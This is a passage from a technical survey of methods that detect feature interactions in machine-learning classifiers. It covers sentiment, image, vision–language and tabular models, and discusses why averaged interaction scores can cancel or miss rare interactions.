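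Fluent rewriting avoids the problem, as in the synonym test on the trolley problem. Kang and colleagues also gave the same puzzle to the small model Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct, which answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 trials. This time SPEX identified different words. Many words in the last sentence, about how "you" haven't yet stretched, had negative effects, and "you haven't yet" formed a strong three-word interaction. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

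The explanation led to an edit that gained nine percentage points and left the text natural, though the model still failed about four times in five. The edit removed the effects of the individual words as well as their interaction, so the gain doesn't show that the three words matter jointly.

A cleaner design would adapt a method from *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). That study scores single features inside a language model, but it checks its procedure on pairs of original and edited SST sentences. One version deletes the only word in a sentence that appears on a list of positive and negative words, so the expected direction of the change is known. A second version adds a short clause such as "it was good" to a sentence without any listed words. These pairs serve as a control, because if the procedure cannot detect an effect that the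 experimenter built in, a failure on ordinary text might be due to the procedure itself.

The restriction to one sentiment word is needed because a second would still carry the sentiment after the first was gone. Testing interactions requires dropping that restriction and writing four versions of each sentence. For "not" and "good", these could be "the acting is not good", "the acting is good", "the acting is not loud" and "the acting is loud". The mixed difference of their four logits involves no blanks, although "loud" is itself a baseline. An investigator could write such sets for a detector's top-ranked pairs and for random pairs, then check whether the top-ranked pairs have larger mixed differences. Negated adjectives would be a suitable control because any competent sentiment classifier should show a large interaction for them.

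### Tokens, stop words and length

BERT splits rare words into pieces, so "lousy" becomes "lou" and "sy", and "unlistenable" becomes four tokens. The sentence about the lousy movie has 20 tokens but only 13 words and punctuation marks, if "'s" counts as one. ArchDetect would need 184 runs instead of 422 if it used whole words as features.

Splitting words can also distort the explanation. Two pieces of one word may interact strongly because neither means much without the other, and such a pair takes up one of the three places in the ranking. In another of Tsang and colleagues' examples, the fragment "oherent" from "incoherent" appears as a separate unit. Their word correlations include only single-token words, which excludes rare words that often carry strong sentiment, like "lousy" and "unwatchable". Kang and colleagues avoid these problems by treating whole words as features, which is the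 better default for explaining a review to a person.

*Stop words* are very common words such as "the" and "to". Tsang and colleagues omit the scores of single stop words from their figures, so the visible scores may not add up to the full change in output. The figures still include stop words inside groups, such as "when you begin to". Removing stop words before running a detector would be a mistake, because they can be part of strong interactions. In Llama's answer to the trolley puzzle, for example, "trolley" and the opening "A" had a strong negative interaction.

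Sentence length determines which detectors are practical. Tsang and colleagues timed the explanation methods on 100 random SST sentences and found that ArchDetect with ArchAttribute was faster than the competing methods. This is plausible because, for a 20-token sentence, STII with 20 random orderings would take about ten times as many classifier runs as ArchDetect.

SPEX and ProxySPEX need fewer runs than ArchDetect for reviews of several hundred words. However, the standard DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. If Kang and colleagues cut off longer reviews, the words after the cut could not affect the logit. That would help explain why SPEX's R² falls so little between 256 and 2,047 words. It would also mean that the longest reviews tested SPEX on far fewer active features than their word counts suggest.

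## What the detectors found in image classifiers

Detectors group an image's pixels into regions and keep or remove each region as a whole, because a photograph isn't already divided into units the way a film review is divided into words. ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels. If every pixel were a feature, there would be 50,176 features and about 1.3 billion pairs, and ArchDetect would need to run the classifier 2.5 billion times. Changing a single pixel also rarely changes the output by much.

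### How the cut limits the findings

Superpixel boundaries tend to follow visible edges. The alternative is a plain grid, such as the 14 by 14 square patches that many vision transformers already use. ArchDetect runs the classifier 1,642 times for 40 superpixels and 38,614 times for this grid, which has 196 features.

Tsang and colleagues represent a photograph as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per region. A conversion step turns the list back into an image, with the regions marked 0 blacked out, and passes it to the classifier. The detector treats the conversion step and the classifier as a single function, so dividing the photograph into different regions can change the interactions even if the classifier and the photograph stay the same.

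The detectors can't find an interaction between parts of the same superpixel. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "dog" only if both eyes are visible, and 0 otherwise. If one superpixel covers both eyes, a detector can only show or hide them together, so the change from 0 to 1 looks like the separate effect of a single feature.

A region boundary that cuts through an object creates an interaction between its halves. If a classifier needs to see a whole wheel and the cut runs through the hub, the mixed difference of the two halves is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. That value is correct, but it mostly reflects where the boundary fell. In general, the mixed difference of regions A and B in the empty context is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all pixel groups that lie inside the two regions and have members in both, so moving the boundary changes which groups are included.

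ArchDetect's merging step can repair a segmentation that is too fine, because it joins the halves of the wheel into one group, but it can't repair one that is too coarse. Very small regions can still cause missed interactions, because neighbouring patches often carry the same information, and this redundancy can mask an interaction in both of ArchDetect's contexts.

### The 2020 test on ResNet-152

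Tsang and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-152 with Quickshift superpixels and a black baseline. They merged the top five interacting pairs of superpixels into groups for their pictures. In a photograph of a Great Dane, the dog's eyes formed a group that supported the classification. In other photographs, the groups covered a leopard's face, the tip of an obelisk and parts of a Polaroid camera. The pictures show only groups with positive attribution, so they leave out interactions that counted against the class. The superpixels that make up a leopard's face would also interact in almost any classifier that needs more than a fragment of the face.

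The numerical test used photographs from MS COCO, a collection with labelled outlines of objects. For each outlined segment, the question was whether it belonged to the class that ResNet-152 ranked highest for the photograph. The *segment AUC* is the probability that a segment of that class gets a higher attribution than a segment of another class. As in the sentiment test, Tsang and colleagues used only the top and bottom tenth of each method's scores:

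| Method | Segment AUC |
|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.919 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.786 |
| MAHE (fits substitute models) | 0.712 |
| Difference | 0.705 |
| STII | 0.626 |
| SII | 0.530 |

Like the phrase correlations, these figures measure attribution rather than detection, so SII's near-chance score doesn't show how well it detects interactions. ArchAttribute's high score means that ResNet-152 usually recognises a cut-out object against black, and that cut-outs of other things rarely raise the score for that class. Difference may do worse partly because removing one of two dogs from a photograph leaves the other.

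The dispute over human labels applies here too. If a network recognises a sled partly by the snow, a method that faithfully credits the snow gets a lower segment AUC.

### The chest X-rays

Tsang and colleagues also applied the method to COVID-Net, a network that distinguishes COVID-19 from other pneumonia and from normal chest X-rays. They randomly selected X-rays that the network had classified as COVID-19. The groups with positive attribution tended to lie on the "great vessels", the large blood vessels near the heart.

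The disease might change how this region looks on an X-ray, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that the network learned a shortcut. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from the front, which enlarges the shadow of the heart and vessels. If the COVID-19 images in the training data came from sicker patients or different hospitals than the other images, the network could have learned that difference instead of signs of infection.

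The baseline could also have affected the result. Air-filled lungs are dark on an X-ray, while the heart and vessels are bright. If the baseline was black, as in the other image experiments, blacking out the vessels would change the image much more than blacking out part of a lung. A detector would then favour the bright centre of the chest even if the network relied on the lungs.

Running the detector on normal X-rays, where the vessels should not stand out in the same way, could help explain why it selected these regions. So could replacing regions with patches from a healthy chest instead of blacking them out, or testing the network on X-rays from a new hospital. Tsang and colleagues report none of these checks, so the example shows only which regions the detector selected.

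### MoXI: choosing patches one at a time

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, use the same two contexts as ArchDetect for a different purpose. Their method, MoXI, looks for a small set of patches that together determine the prediction. It has two versions:

- *Insertion* starts from an empty image and, at each step, adds the patch that raises the output most.
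- *Deletion* starts from the full image and, at each step, removes the patch whose loss lowers the output most.

The interactions are implicit in these steps. If S is the set of patches already inserted, the gain from adding patch b is

v(S with b) − v(S) = [v(b) − v(∅)] + [v(S with b) − v(S) − v(b) + v(∅)]

The first bracket is the effect of b alone, and the second is the mixed difference of b and S in the empty context, with S treated as one feature. A patch that repeats information already in S has a large negative mixed difference, so the search skips it. Deletion works the same way in the full context. Unlike ArchDetect, MoXI does not rank pairs, so it is not a detector in the same sense.

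A task with a known rule shows why the interaction term matters. Sumiyasu and colleagues arranged four handwritten digits in a square and trained a ResNet-18 to output the sum of the *different* digits. For 8, 8, 5 and 4 the answer is 17. An ideal network outputs 8 whether it sees one 8 or both, so the mixed difference of the two 8s in the empty context is 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −8. Ranking the digits by the effect of each on its own would put both 8s first, whereas MoXI would choose 8, 5 and 4. On 10,000 test images with the largest digit repeated, MoXI reached higher accuracy than rankings based on single-patch scores when two or three digits were visible.

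The main experiment used a small vision transformer, ViT-T, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Sumiyasu and colleagues removed patches by dropping their tokens. With only 4% of each image visible, about eight patches, the model was 90% accurate when MoXI chose the patches. Accuracy was 25% with patches chosen by estimated Shapley values, and 4% and 2% with two popular heat-map methods, attention rollout and Grad-CAM. In the deletion test, hiding a tenth of each image cut accuracy to 16% when MoXI chose the patches, and to about 79% when the heat-map methods did.

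These gaps overstate MoXI's advantage as an explanation. The search picks patches by how much they raise the score of the correct class, and the test counts how often the network predicts that class, so MoXI optimises almost exactly what the test measures. Eight patches that are enough on their own may not be the ones the network relies on in the full photograph. Sumiyasu and colleagues also note that the search can stop while confidence in the correct class is still very low, and that the prediction may fluctuate if more patches are added. The deletion result is more convincing because it starts from the intact photograph. It also held up when they covered the chosen patches with heavy noise or fog instead of removing them, so it is less likely to be an artefact of one kind of masking.

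The insertion and deletion versions often select different regions. In a picture of a duck on the sea, insertion selected patches of both duck and water, while deletion selected only the duck. This fits the low overlap that Tsang and colleagues found between the top pairs in the empty and full contexts. Water may add information when only a piece of the duck is visible but be unnecessary when the whole duck is there.

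MoXI also needs few runs of the classifier, because the search stops once the prediction is correct (or, in deletion, wrong). The median insertion search took six steps, or 1,161 runs for an image of 196 patches. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) adapts the approach to networks that locate objects and selects several patches per step.

### H-Sets: interactions between pixels

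Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, avoid fixed regions by working with pixels. Their method needs access to the network's gradients, which a black-box method doesn't have. It builds groups as follows:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program for outlining objects, divides the image into candidate regions.
2. In a region, the search starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score.
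3. It computes the mixed second derivatives of the class logit for that pixel and every other pixel, and adds the pixels whose value exceeds 0.5.
4. It repeats this from the added pixels until the group has 2,000 pixels.
5. After building five groups, it scores each from gradients along a path from the baseline to the image.

Second derivatives are zero on the linear pieces of a ReLU network, so Mehrotra and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation. The interactions they measure are therefore those of a slightly different network. They apply the threshold to the signed derivative, which leaves out pairs with strongly negative interactions. The group scores use absolute values, so they can't show that a group counts against the class.

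The comparison with Archipelago and MoXI covers four convolutional networks on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. *Faithfulness* here is the average drop in the output for the predicted class as the highest-scoring pixels are replaced with noisy estimates from their surroundings. *Sparsity* is the Gini index of the scores, which is close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the score:

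| Images and network | Faithfulness: Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | Sparsity: Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
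| Birds, ResNet | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Birds, DenseNet | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Birds, MobileNet | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

H-Sets has the highest faithfulness in every row and is usually the sparsest. But H-Sets uses the network's derivatives, while the other two methods only run the network, so a gap between them is weak evidence of how well ArchDetect chooses pairs. Archipelago gives every pixel in a group the same score, so the order in which the test removes those pixels is arbitrary. Sparsity also depends on how the scores are displayed. If the whole score is spread equally over a share q of the pixels, the Gini index is 1 − q, so smaller groups get a higher index whether or not they are the right ones.

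Mehrotra and colleagues' supplementary results weaken the claim further. On ImageNet, DeepLIFT, a gradient-like method that scores pixels individually, reached 0.431 on VGG and 0.425 on DenseNet, compared with 0.34 and 0.38 for H-Sets. On the bird images, Integrated Gradients beat Archipelago on all four networks and MoXI on three. Mehrotra and colleagues also correlated the scores of random sets of pixels with the change in output when those pixels were replaced. H-Sets' correlation was 0.251 in one case and at most 0.13 in the other seven.

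Their own variations of the method raise the question of how much the interactions contribute:

- *Segmentation.* Without any segmentation, faithfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.18 for ResNet on ImageNet but changed by at most 0.01 for the other three networks. On the birds it fell by 0.04 to 0.09 for three networks and rose by 0.02 for MobileNet. Quickshift mostly gave results between those of SAM and no segmentation, or close to both.
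- *Starting pixel.* Starting from a random pixel in each SAM region instead of the one with the highest Integrated Gradients score lowered faithfulness in all eight cases, by up to 0.15.
- *Interaction threshold.* Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 left faithfulness between 0.37 and 0.41 for MobileNet on ImageNet.

A single-pixel method chooses where a group starts, and that choice matters more consistently than the segmentation. The threshold for how strong an interaction must be to join a group has little effect, though one would expect it to have more if the interactions drove the high scores. The segmentation result also doesn't transfer to ArchDetect, where the regions are the features themselves rather than just a guide to where a group starts.

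Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether SAM forces the explanation onto recognisable objects. They used DecoyMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with a meaningless patch that is correlated with the digit in training. H-Sets highlighted the patch as well as the digit, so segmentation did not hide the shortcut. The evidence is one figure, without scores or a comparison method. The patch is also informative by itself, so a single-feature method could find it. A test of interaction detection would need two patches that reveal the label only in combination.

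### Vision transformers and vision–language models

Mehrotra and colleagues have not adapted H-Sets to vision transformers. A black-box method can run on these models unchanged, but *ShapBPT* (2026), which scores image regions that follow the picture's content, notes that transformers withstand masking well and are therefore harder to analyse by hiding parts of the image. On a Swin transformer, the methods it was compared with gave a lot of weight to the background. If hiding almost any region leaves the output unchanged, mixed differences in the full context will also be close to zero.

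Recent black-box work on interactions has focused on models that combine images and text. CLIP, for example, uses separate networks to encode an image and a caption as lists of numbers, then outputs the cosine similarity of the two lists. Since that calculation multiplies the two encodings, image patches and words interact almost by construction, so the aim is to find which patch goes with which word.

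*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) treats both image patches and words as features. Its method, FIxLIP, keeps each feature with probability p and fits a function with single-feature and pairwise terms to the model's outputs. Each pairwise term estimates D(p), the mixed difference averaged over contexts drawn with that probability. Setting p to 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5 keeps the masked inputs closer to the originals, which partly answers the objection that they are off-distribution.

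Because the encoders are separate, 2,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions need only 3,000 encoder runs, and comparing every image with every caption then gives two million outputs. Baniecki and colleagues measured a speed-up of more than 20 times for the model runs and about five times for the whole procedure.

The FIxLIP test used composites of four ImageNet pictures, each with a caption naming one to four of the objects. The score is the share of total interaction strength that has the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the other pictures. Random scores give 0.25.

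| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single features, uses gradients) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (single features) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| XCLIP (image–word pairs, uses derivatives) | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Single-feature methods can't pass this test when there are several objects, because one score per patch doesn't show which word the patch belongs to, so Baniecki and colleagues call it a sanity check. XCLIP did best with four objects, but it scores only image–word pairs and did poorly on a second test, predicting which sets of features keep the similarity high. FIxLIP did well on both tests.

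Larger models are harder to explain in this way. A version of CLIP with 196 patches and a 30-token caption has 25,425 feature pairs, and faithfulness falls as the number of features grows. For models this large, FIxLIP by default keeps only the 72 features with the strongest single scores, which can discard a feature that matters only in combination. Thies and colleagues reduced the number of runs instead of the number of features. On 200 captioned photographs with about 60 to 72 features, their tree-based ProxySHAP outperformed both FIxLIP's regression and ProxySPEX at budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 runs.

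Baniecki and colleagues suggest using Archipelago to choose which pairs to estimate. This would take very little compute for pairs of a patch and a word, because the image and the caption have separate encoders. ArchDetect's two contexts require only the full image, the empty image, each patch alone, and the image with each patch removed in turn, which makes 394 image versions. The caption needs 62 versions. These 456 encoder runs would be enough to score all 5,880 patch-word pairs, though only in those two contexts.

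Some of the strongest interactions in these models look like shortcuts. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction was between "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". They remark that the model could be called right for the wrong reasons. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which computes Shapley interactions between words and patches, describes a model that answered a question about an image incorrectly, and whose high confidence in that answer came from background words and unrelated patches.

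The "dollar" example is easy to check without masking. One could edit the photograph so that the print reads "parking", replace "doll" in the caption with "puppet", and compute the mixed difference from the four combinations of photograph and caption. A large positive value would confirm that the model matches the letters, and the result would not depend on how the model responds to missing patches.

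## When local interactions disappear from the average

The detectors described so far explain one prediction at a time, but someone auditing a classifier usually also wants to know which interactions it relies on in general. Averaging each pair's scores over many inputs gives a general ranking. However, a pair that interacts strongly in single predictions can have an average near zero, and a pair near the top of the ranking may play no part in a given prediction.

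### Opposite signs

The interaction in f = x₁x₂x₃, which cancelled earlier across the contexts of a single input, can also cancel across inputs. Suppose each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the baseline replaces a removed feature with its opposite. With feature 3 kept, the mixed difference of features 1 and 2 is 4x₁x₂x₃, which is +4 for half of the inputs and −4 for the other half. Its average over inputs is 0, but its average absolute value is 4.

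A *partial dependence plot* has the same problem. It shows the model's average output when one or two features are fixed at chosen values and the others take their values from the data. For any choice of x₁ and x₂, the output is x₁x₂ for half of the data and −x₁x₂ for the other half, so the plot for this pair is flat.

With marginal replacement, signed interactions average to zero for every pair of independent features, however strong the interactions are. Here v(S) is already an average over typical values of the removed features, so averaging it over the dataset as well gives the model's mean output for any S. The four terms of the mixed difference therefore have the same average and cancel.

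Large local interactions can nearly cancel in a signed average. For a model of medical insurance charges, Oh computed the mixed difference between smoking and all the other features taken as one group. It averaged +7,198 dollars for smokers with a body-mass index (BMI) of 30 or more (only seven people) and −8,804 dollars for smokers with a BMI below 30. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the signed average would be about −800 dollars, a tenth of the interaction's typical size. Smoking alone raises the predicted charge by about 18,800 dollars. With the interaction, the increase is roughly 26,000 dollars for the higher-BMI group and 10,000 dollars for the lower-BMI group.

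### Rare interactions

Suppose one feature pair has a mixed difference of 4 in 1% of inputs and 0 in the rest, and another has 0.05 in every input. The averages are 0.04 and 0.05, so the second pair ranks higher despite its smaller maximum. None of the values are negative, so taking absolute values before averaging doesn't change the ranking.

Most interactions between words are rare, because two words such as "never" and "fails" can interact only in a review that contains both. A small sample may also miss a rare interaction altogether. If it occurs in 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 contains no example of it 37% of the time.

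### Interactions that are absent from one input

Conversely, a pair that ranks high overall may not matter for a particular prediction. For example, let f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). For the input (1, 1), the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the input (0.4, 0.4), all four outputs are 0, so the mixed difference is 0. If both features are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the mixed difference averages about 0.17 but is zero for half of the inputs.

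In *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2025) formalize this distinction. They assume the expected outcome is a sum of rules, each adding a fixed amount when all its threshold conditions hold. An interaction then applies to an input only if the input meets every condition of the rule. Their method looks for groups of features that often occur together on the decision paths of a random forest. It keeps a group only if it is common both in the whole forest and on the paths the input takes. The method needs access to the trees, so it isn't black-box.

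Their definition doesn't always agree with the mixed difference. In the ReLU example, moving the baseline to (1, 1) changes the mixed difference at (0.4, 0.4) to 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.2. In Oh's AND example, the rule was inactive because one of its two conditions failed, but the mixed difference was −0.25. A mixed difference compares the input with a baseline, so it can be nonzero when the rule holds at the baseline but not at the input.

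### Cancellation inside a single score

Even one explanation can lose an interaction before any averaging over inputs. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give the example m = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.3. At the input (1, −0.7), marginal replacement gives these outputs:

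| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 |
| Only 1 | 1.0 |
| Only 2 | −0.7 |
| Both | −1.1 |

Feature 1 raises the output by 0.4 if it joins first and lowers it by 0.4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. The pair's mixed difference is −0.8. A user who saw only the Shapley values would conclude that feature 1 had no effect on this prediction.

The usual global importance score averages the absolute Shapley values over a dataset, and this input adds nothing to it. Hiabu and colleagues suggest splitting each Shapley value into the feature's main effect and its share of each interaction, then adding the absolute values of the parts. For this input, that gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the two features were instead uncorrelated and always +1 or −1, the usual importance of feature 1 would be 1 and their version would be 2.

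The drawback is that the number of parts doubles with every added feature. Hiabu and colleagues can compute the parts exactly for boosted trees of limited depth, because each tree uses only a few features. The calculation isn't feasible for a general network with many inputs.

Oh found a similar case in a model that rates red wines. Alcohol had almost the same Shapley value for two wines (0.170 and 0.175), but the interaction part of its effect was 0.008 for one and 0.078 for the other.

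### Averaging sizes instead of signed values

A simple remedy for opposite signs is to average absolute or squared mixed differences. The table compares these summaries for the examples above, with the root mean square (the square root of the average square) in the same units as the output:

| Pair | Signed mean | Mean size | Root mean square | Share of inputs with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
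| Features 1 and 2 in x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 in 1% of inputs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1% |
| 0.05 in every input | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 50% |

Squaring also helps when an interaction is rare, because it ranks the rare pair well above the weak but constant one. But a pair with a mixed difference of 0.4 in every input would have the same root mean square as the rare pair, so the share of inputs in which the pair interacts is also worth reporting. Squaring across inputs has the same drawbacks as squaring across contexts.

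Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, averaged squared mixed derivatives over four inputs: those closest to the dataset's mean, minimum and mode, plus one random input. They chose this set by trying many combinations on synthetic functions, and kept it small because higher-order derivatives take a lot of compute. Four inputs are too few for rare interactions. An interaction that occurs in 1% of inputs has a 96% chance of being absent from four random ones. For two-class classifiers, Lerman and colleagues kept the sign of the derivative, so positive and negative values can cancel again.

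Absolute values also accumulate estimation noise. Suppose a detector estimates each mixed difference by sampling, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1. The mean absolute estimate is then about 0.08 for a pair with no interaction and about 0.09 for the pair whose true mixed difference is 0.05 in every input. Explaining more inputs doesn't bring the 0.08 closer to zero, because absolute errors can't cancel. A signed average over 1,000 inputs would separate the two pairs, since its standard error is about 0.003.

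One solution is to estimate each mixed difference twice from separate samples and average the products of the two estimates. The errors are independent, so they cancel on average and leave the mean square of the true differences. ArchDetect with a fixed baseline has no sampling error, so it doesn't need this correction.

Some of the apparent noise comes from the model. Oh trained models on an additive function, which has no interactions, and measured the largest interaction score of any feature pair relative to the standard deviation of the output. For a random forest, this was 0.069 with a sampling method and 0.047 with an exact method for trees, so the forest itself had learned small interactions.

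Despite these problems, averaging local scores ranked the true pairs first for all three local methods and every model in Oh's tests on synthetic functions with eight features. Friedman and Popescu's *H-statistic* did worse. It measures the share of the variation in a pair's partial dependence that the two features' separate effects don't explain. Its precision was perfect on the random forest but 0.54 on XGBoost and 0.15 on a neural network.

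*Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) traces such errors to the statistic's denominator. If a pair's interaction has a variance of 1 and its main effects have a variance of 99, its H-statistic (in the usual squared form) is 0.01. A pair of irrelevant features whose interaction and main effects each have a variance of 0.0001 gets 0.5. On XGBoost models of twelve known functions, the top 15 pairs by the H-statistic included on average 48% of the true interactions, compared with 88% for a score without the denominator. In the runs examined in detail, 88% of the false pairs in the H-statistic's top 15 joined two irrelevant features. Removing the denominator doesn't solve the problem of opposite signs, because the numerator still comes from partial dependence and is zero for features 1 and 2 in x₁x₂x₃.

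### Counting how often a pair appears

One can count the inputs in which the detector reports a pair instead of averaging the pair's scores. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues did this in *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) for AutoInt, a network that predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. They ran the detector MADEX on 1,000 users' records from each of two public datasets, Avazu and Criteo, and counted how often it returned each group of features. At 6,000 altered inputs per record, each dataset required 6 million runs of the network but took less than an hour on one server.

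In the Avazu data, the most frequent group paired the device's IP address with the hour and appeared in 525 of the 1,000 records. Tsang and colleagues attribute this to time zones, since the hours are in universal time and an IP address indicates the user's location. The tenth most frequent group appeared in 179 records. In the Criteo data, the top group appeared in 691 records. If the detector had picked groups of two or three features at random, a top count above 71 for Avazu or above 25 for Criteo would have been unlikely (p < 0.05).

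A global ranking can also differ greatly from a local one. The detector did not report the top-ranked pair in 475 of the 1,000 Avazu records, or the tenth-ranked group in 821. An explanation that listed the global top ten for every user would often include interactions that the detector hadn't found for that user.

There is some evidence that the frequent interactions are useful. Tsang and colleagues added them as new input columns to other click-prediction models. On Criteo, the AUC of a model called DeepFM rose from 0.8079 to 0.8097, a meaningful gain for that benchmark. On Avazu, the gains were at most 0.0003, and AutoInt itself didn't improve.

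Counting discards the size and sign of an interaction, so opposite signs don't cancel, but rare interactions get low counts however strong they are. A pair that interacts in 1% of inputs would appear in about 10 of 1,000 records, which is below both chance thresholds. A weak pair that appears on the list every time would get the maximum count. Overlapping groups also split the counts. If the detector returns the IP address, the hour and the device's identifier as a triple, a pair within that triple isn't counted unless the detector also returns it separately.

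For text, it makes more sense to count interactions only among inputs that contain the relevant words. Tsang and colleagues collected 40 sentences from IMDb reviews for each of several word pairs and ran the detector on a sentiment classifier. It found an interaction between "never" and "fails" in 36 of the 40 sentences, between "not" and "good" in 27, and between "not" and "bad" in 25. In a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA, the detector found an interaction among the letters of the known binding sequence CACGTG in 97.3% of the 187 places where the sequence occurred. Conditional counts like these don't penalize interactions for being rare, but someone first has to choose which combinations to test.

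### Splitting the data into regions

Another option is to divide the inputs into groups within which the effects are similar and report an average for each group. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) do this with the GADGET method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. For each input, GADGET varies one feature over its range, holds the others fixed and records the curve of outputs. It then subtracts each curve's mean, which removes everything that doesn't involve the varied feature. Any remaining differences between the curves must come from interactions.

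GADGET measures this disagreement as the squared distance between the curves and their average. It tries every way to split the data in two on each candidate feature, such as x₃ > 0 and x₃ ≤ 0, and keeps the split that reduces the disagreement most. It then repeats the search within each part, as a decision tree does.

GADGET was tested on a small neural network trained on 500 examples. The target was 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ is above 0 and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise, plus noise. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was almost flat, as if x₁ had no influence. GADGET split the data once, close to x₃ = 0, and the curves for individual examples within each part then nearly coincided.

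*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures the disagreement as a root mean square, in the units of the output. For the noise-free function with x₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1, this value is about 1.7 before the split and 0 after it.

GRANITE, Herbinger and colleagues' more recent method, applies the same idea to data on hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the average curve for the hour describes neither kind of day. Whether a day is a working day affects the model only through interactions, so a ranking of main effects would omit it. The ranking of other features also changes between regions. No feature matters much in the early morning. After that, temperature matters more than the year on non-working days, and the year matters more on working days.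 With boosted trees, one level of splits left 30% of the original disagreement on test data, two left 12% and three left 4%.

GRANITE can also leave pairwise interactions in place and split only to remove interactions among three or more features. For example, suppose a function equals x₁ + 0.7x₁x₂ when x₃ is at least 0 and −x₁ + 0.7x₁x₄ otherwise. Averaging over all inputs would give both products a coefficient of 0.35. A single split on x₃ leaves only one product in each region, with its true coefficient of 0.7.

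Regions work less well when an effect changes gradually. For 3x₁x₂, with x₂ spread evenly between −1 and 1, splitting the range of x₂ into two equal regions leaves 25% of the disagreement in the curves for x₁, and splitting it into four leaves about 6%. If x₁ multiplies the sum of five such features, splitting each one's range in half still leaves 25% and produces 32 regions, more than most readers would want explained separately.

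The search can also fail on the three-feature product. If GADGET uses only the curves for x₁, each curve is x₁ or −x₁, depending on the sign of x₂x₃. After a split on x₂, each half still contains equal numbers of both curves, so the split brings no gain. Only a further split on x₃ separates them, and a search that stops as soon as a split brings no gain would never reach it. GRANITE grows the whole tree before pruning it, which helps only if the first split happens to fall on x₂ or x₃.

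GRANITE also needs the model's output for every combination of one input's feature value with another input's remaining features. With 1,000 inputs, that is a million runs per feature. Herbinger and colleagues have applied it only to tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. Reviews would need a substitute for such columns, such as one recording whether the text contains "not".

### Localized CBFI

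Oh's method, *localized CBFI* (case-based feature importance), compares each feature with all the others as a group, as in the insurance example. It replaces features with values from randomly drawn rows. For each row it needs three model runs per feature, plus one for the row itself and one for the original input. It averages the sizes of the differences over the rows to score how much each feature interacts with any of the others. It can then compute mixed differences only for pairs of the highest-scoring features.

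The two-stage search saves a lot of compute when explaining many inputs. Oh hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features, and the 12 highest-scoring features always included all ten members of those pairs. With 50 features, the two-stage search took 4 seconds per input instead of 41 and found the same share of the true pairs, about 71%, which was about 10 percentage points less than the Shapley-based methods found.

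The first stage needs to average absolute values because a feature's interactions with different partners can cancel. For f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the mixed difference is +1 for features 1 and 2 and −1 for features 1 and 3, but 0 for feature 1 against the other two together. Random draws usually avoid this cancellation, so the average absolute value is above zero. The second stage tests pairs only with all other features kept, so it misses interactions that redundant evidence hides.

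An earlier version of the study, Oh's *Beyond feature attribution* (2026), reported that smoking had almost no main effect on the predicted insurance charge and acted almost entirely through interactions. The later version corrects this, finding that smoking's average effect is 8,207 dollars in size and that its effect alone averages 7,776 dollars. Oh attributes the earlier result to a rule that credited a feature with an effect of its own only if that feature alone matched the accuracy of the full model.

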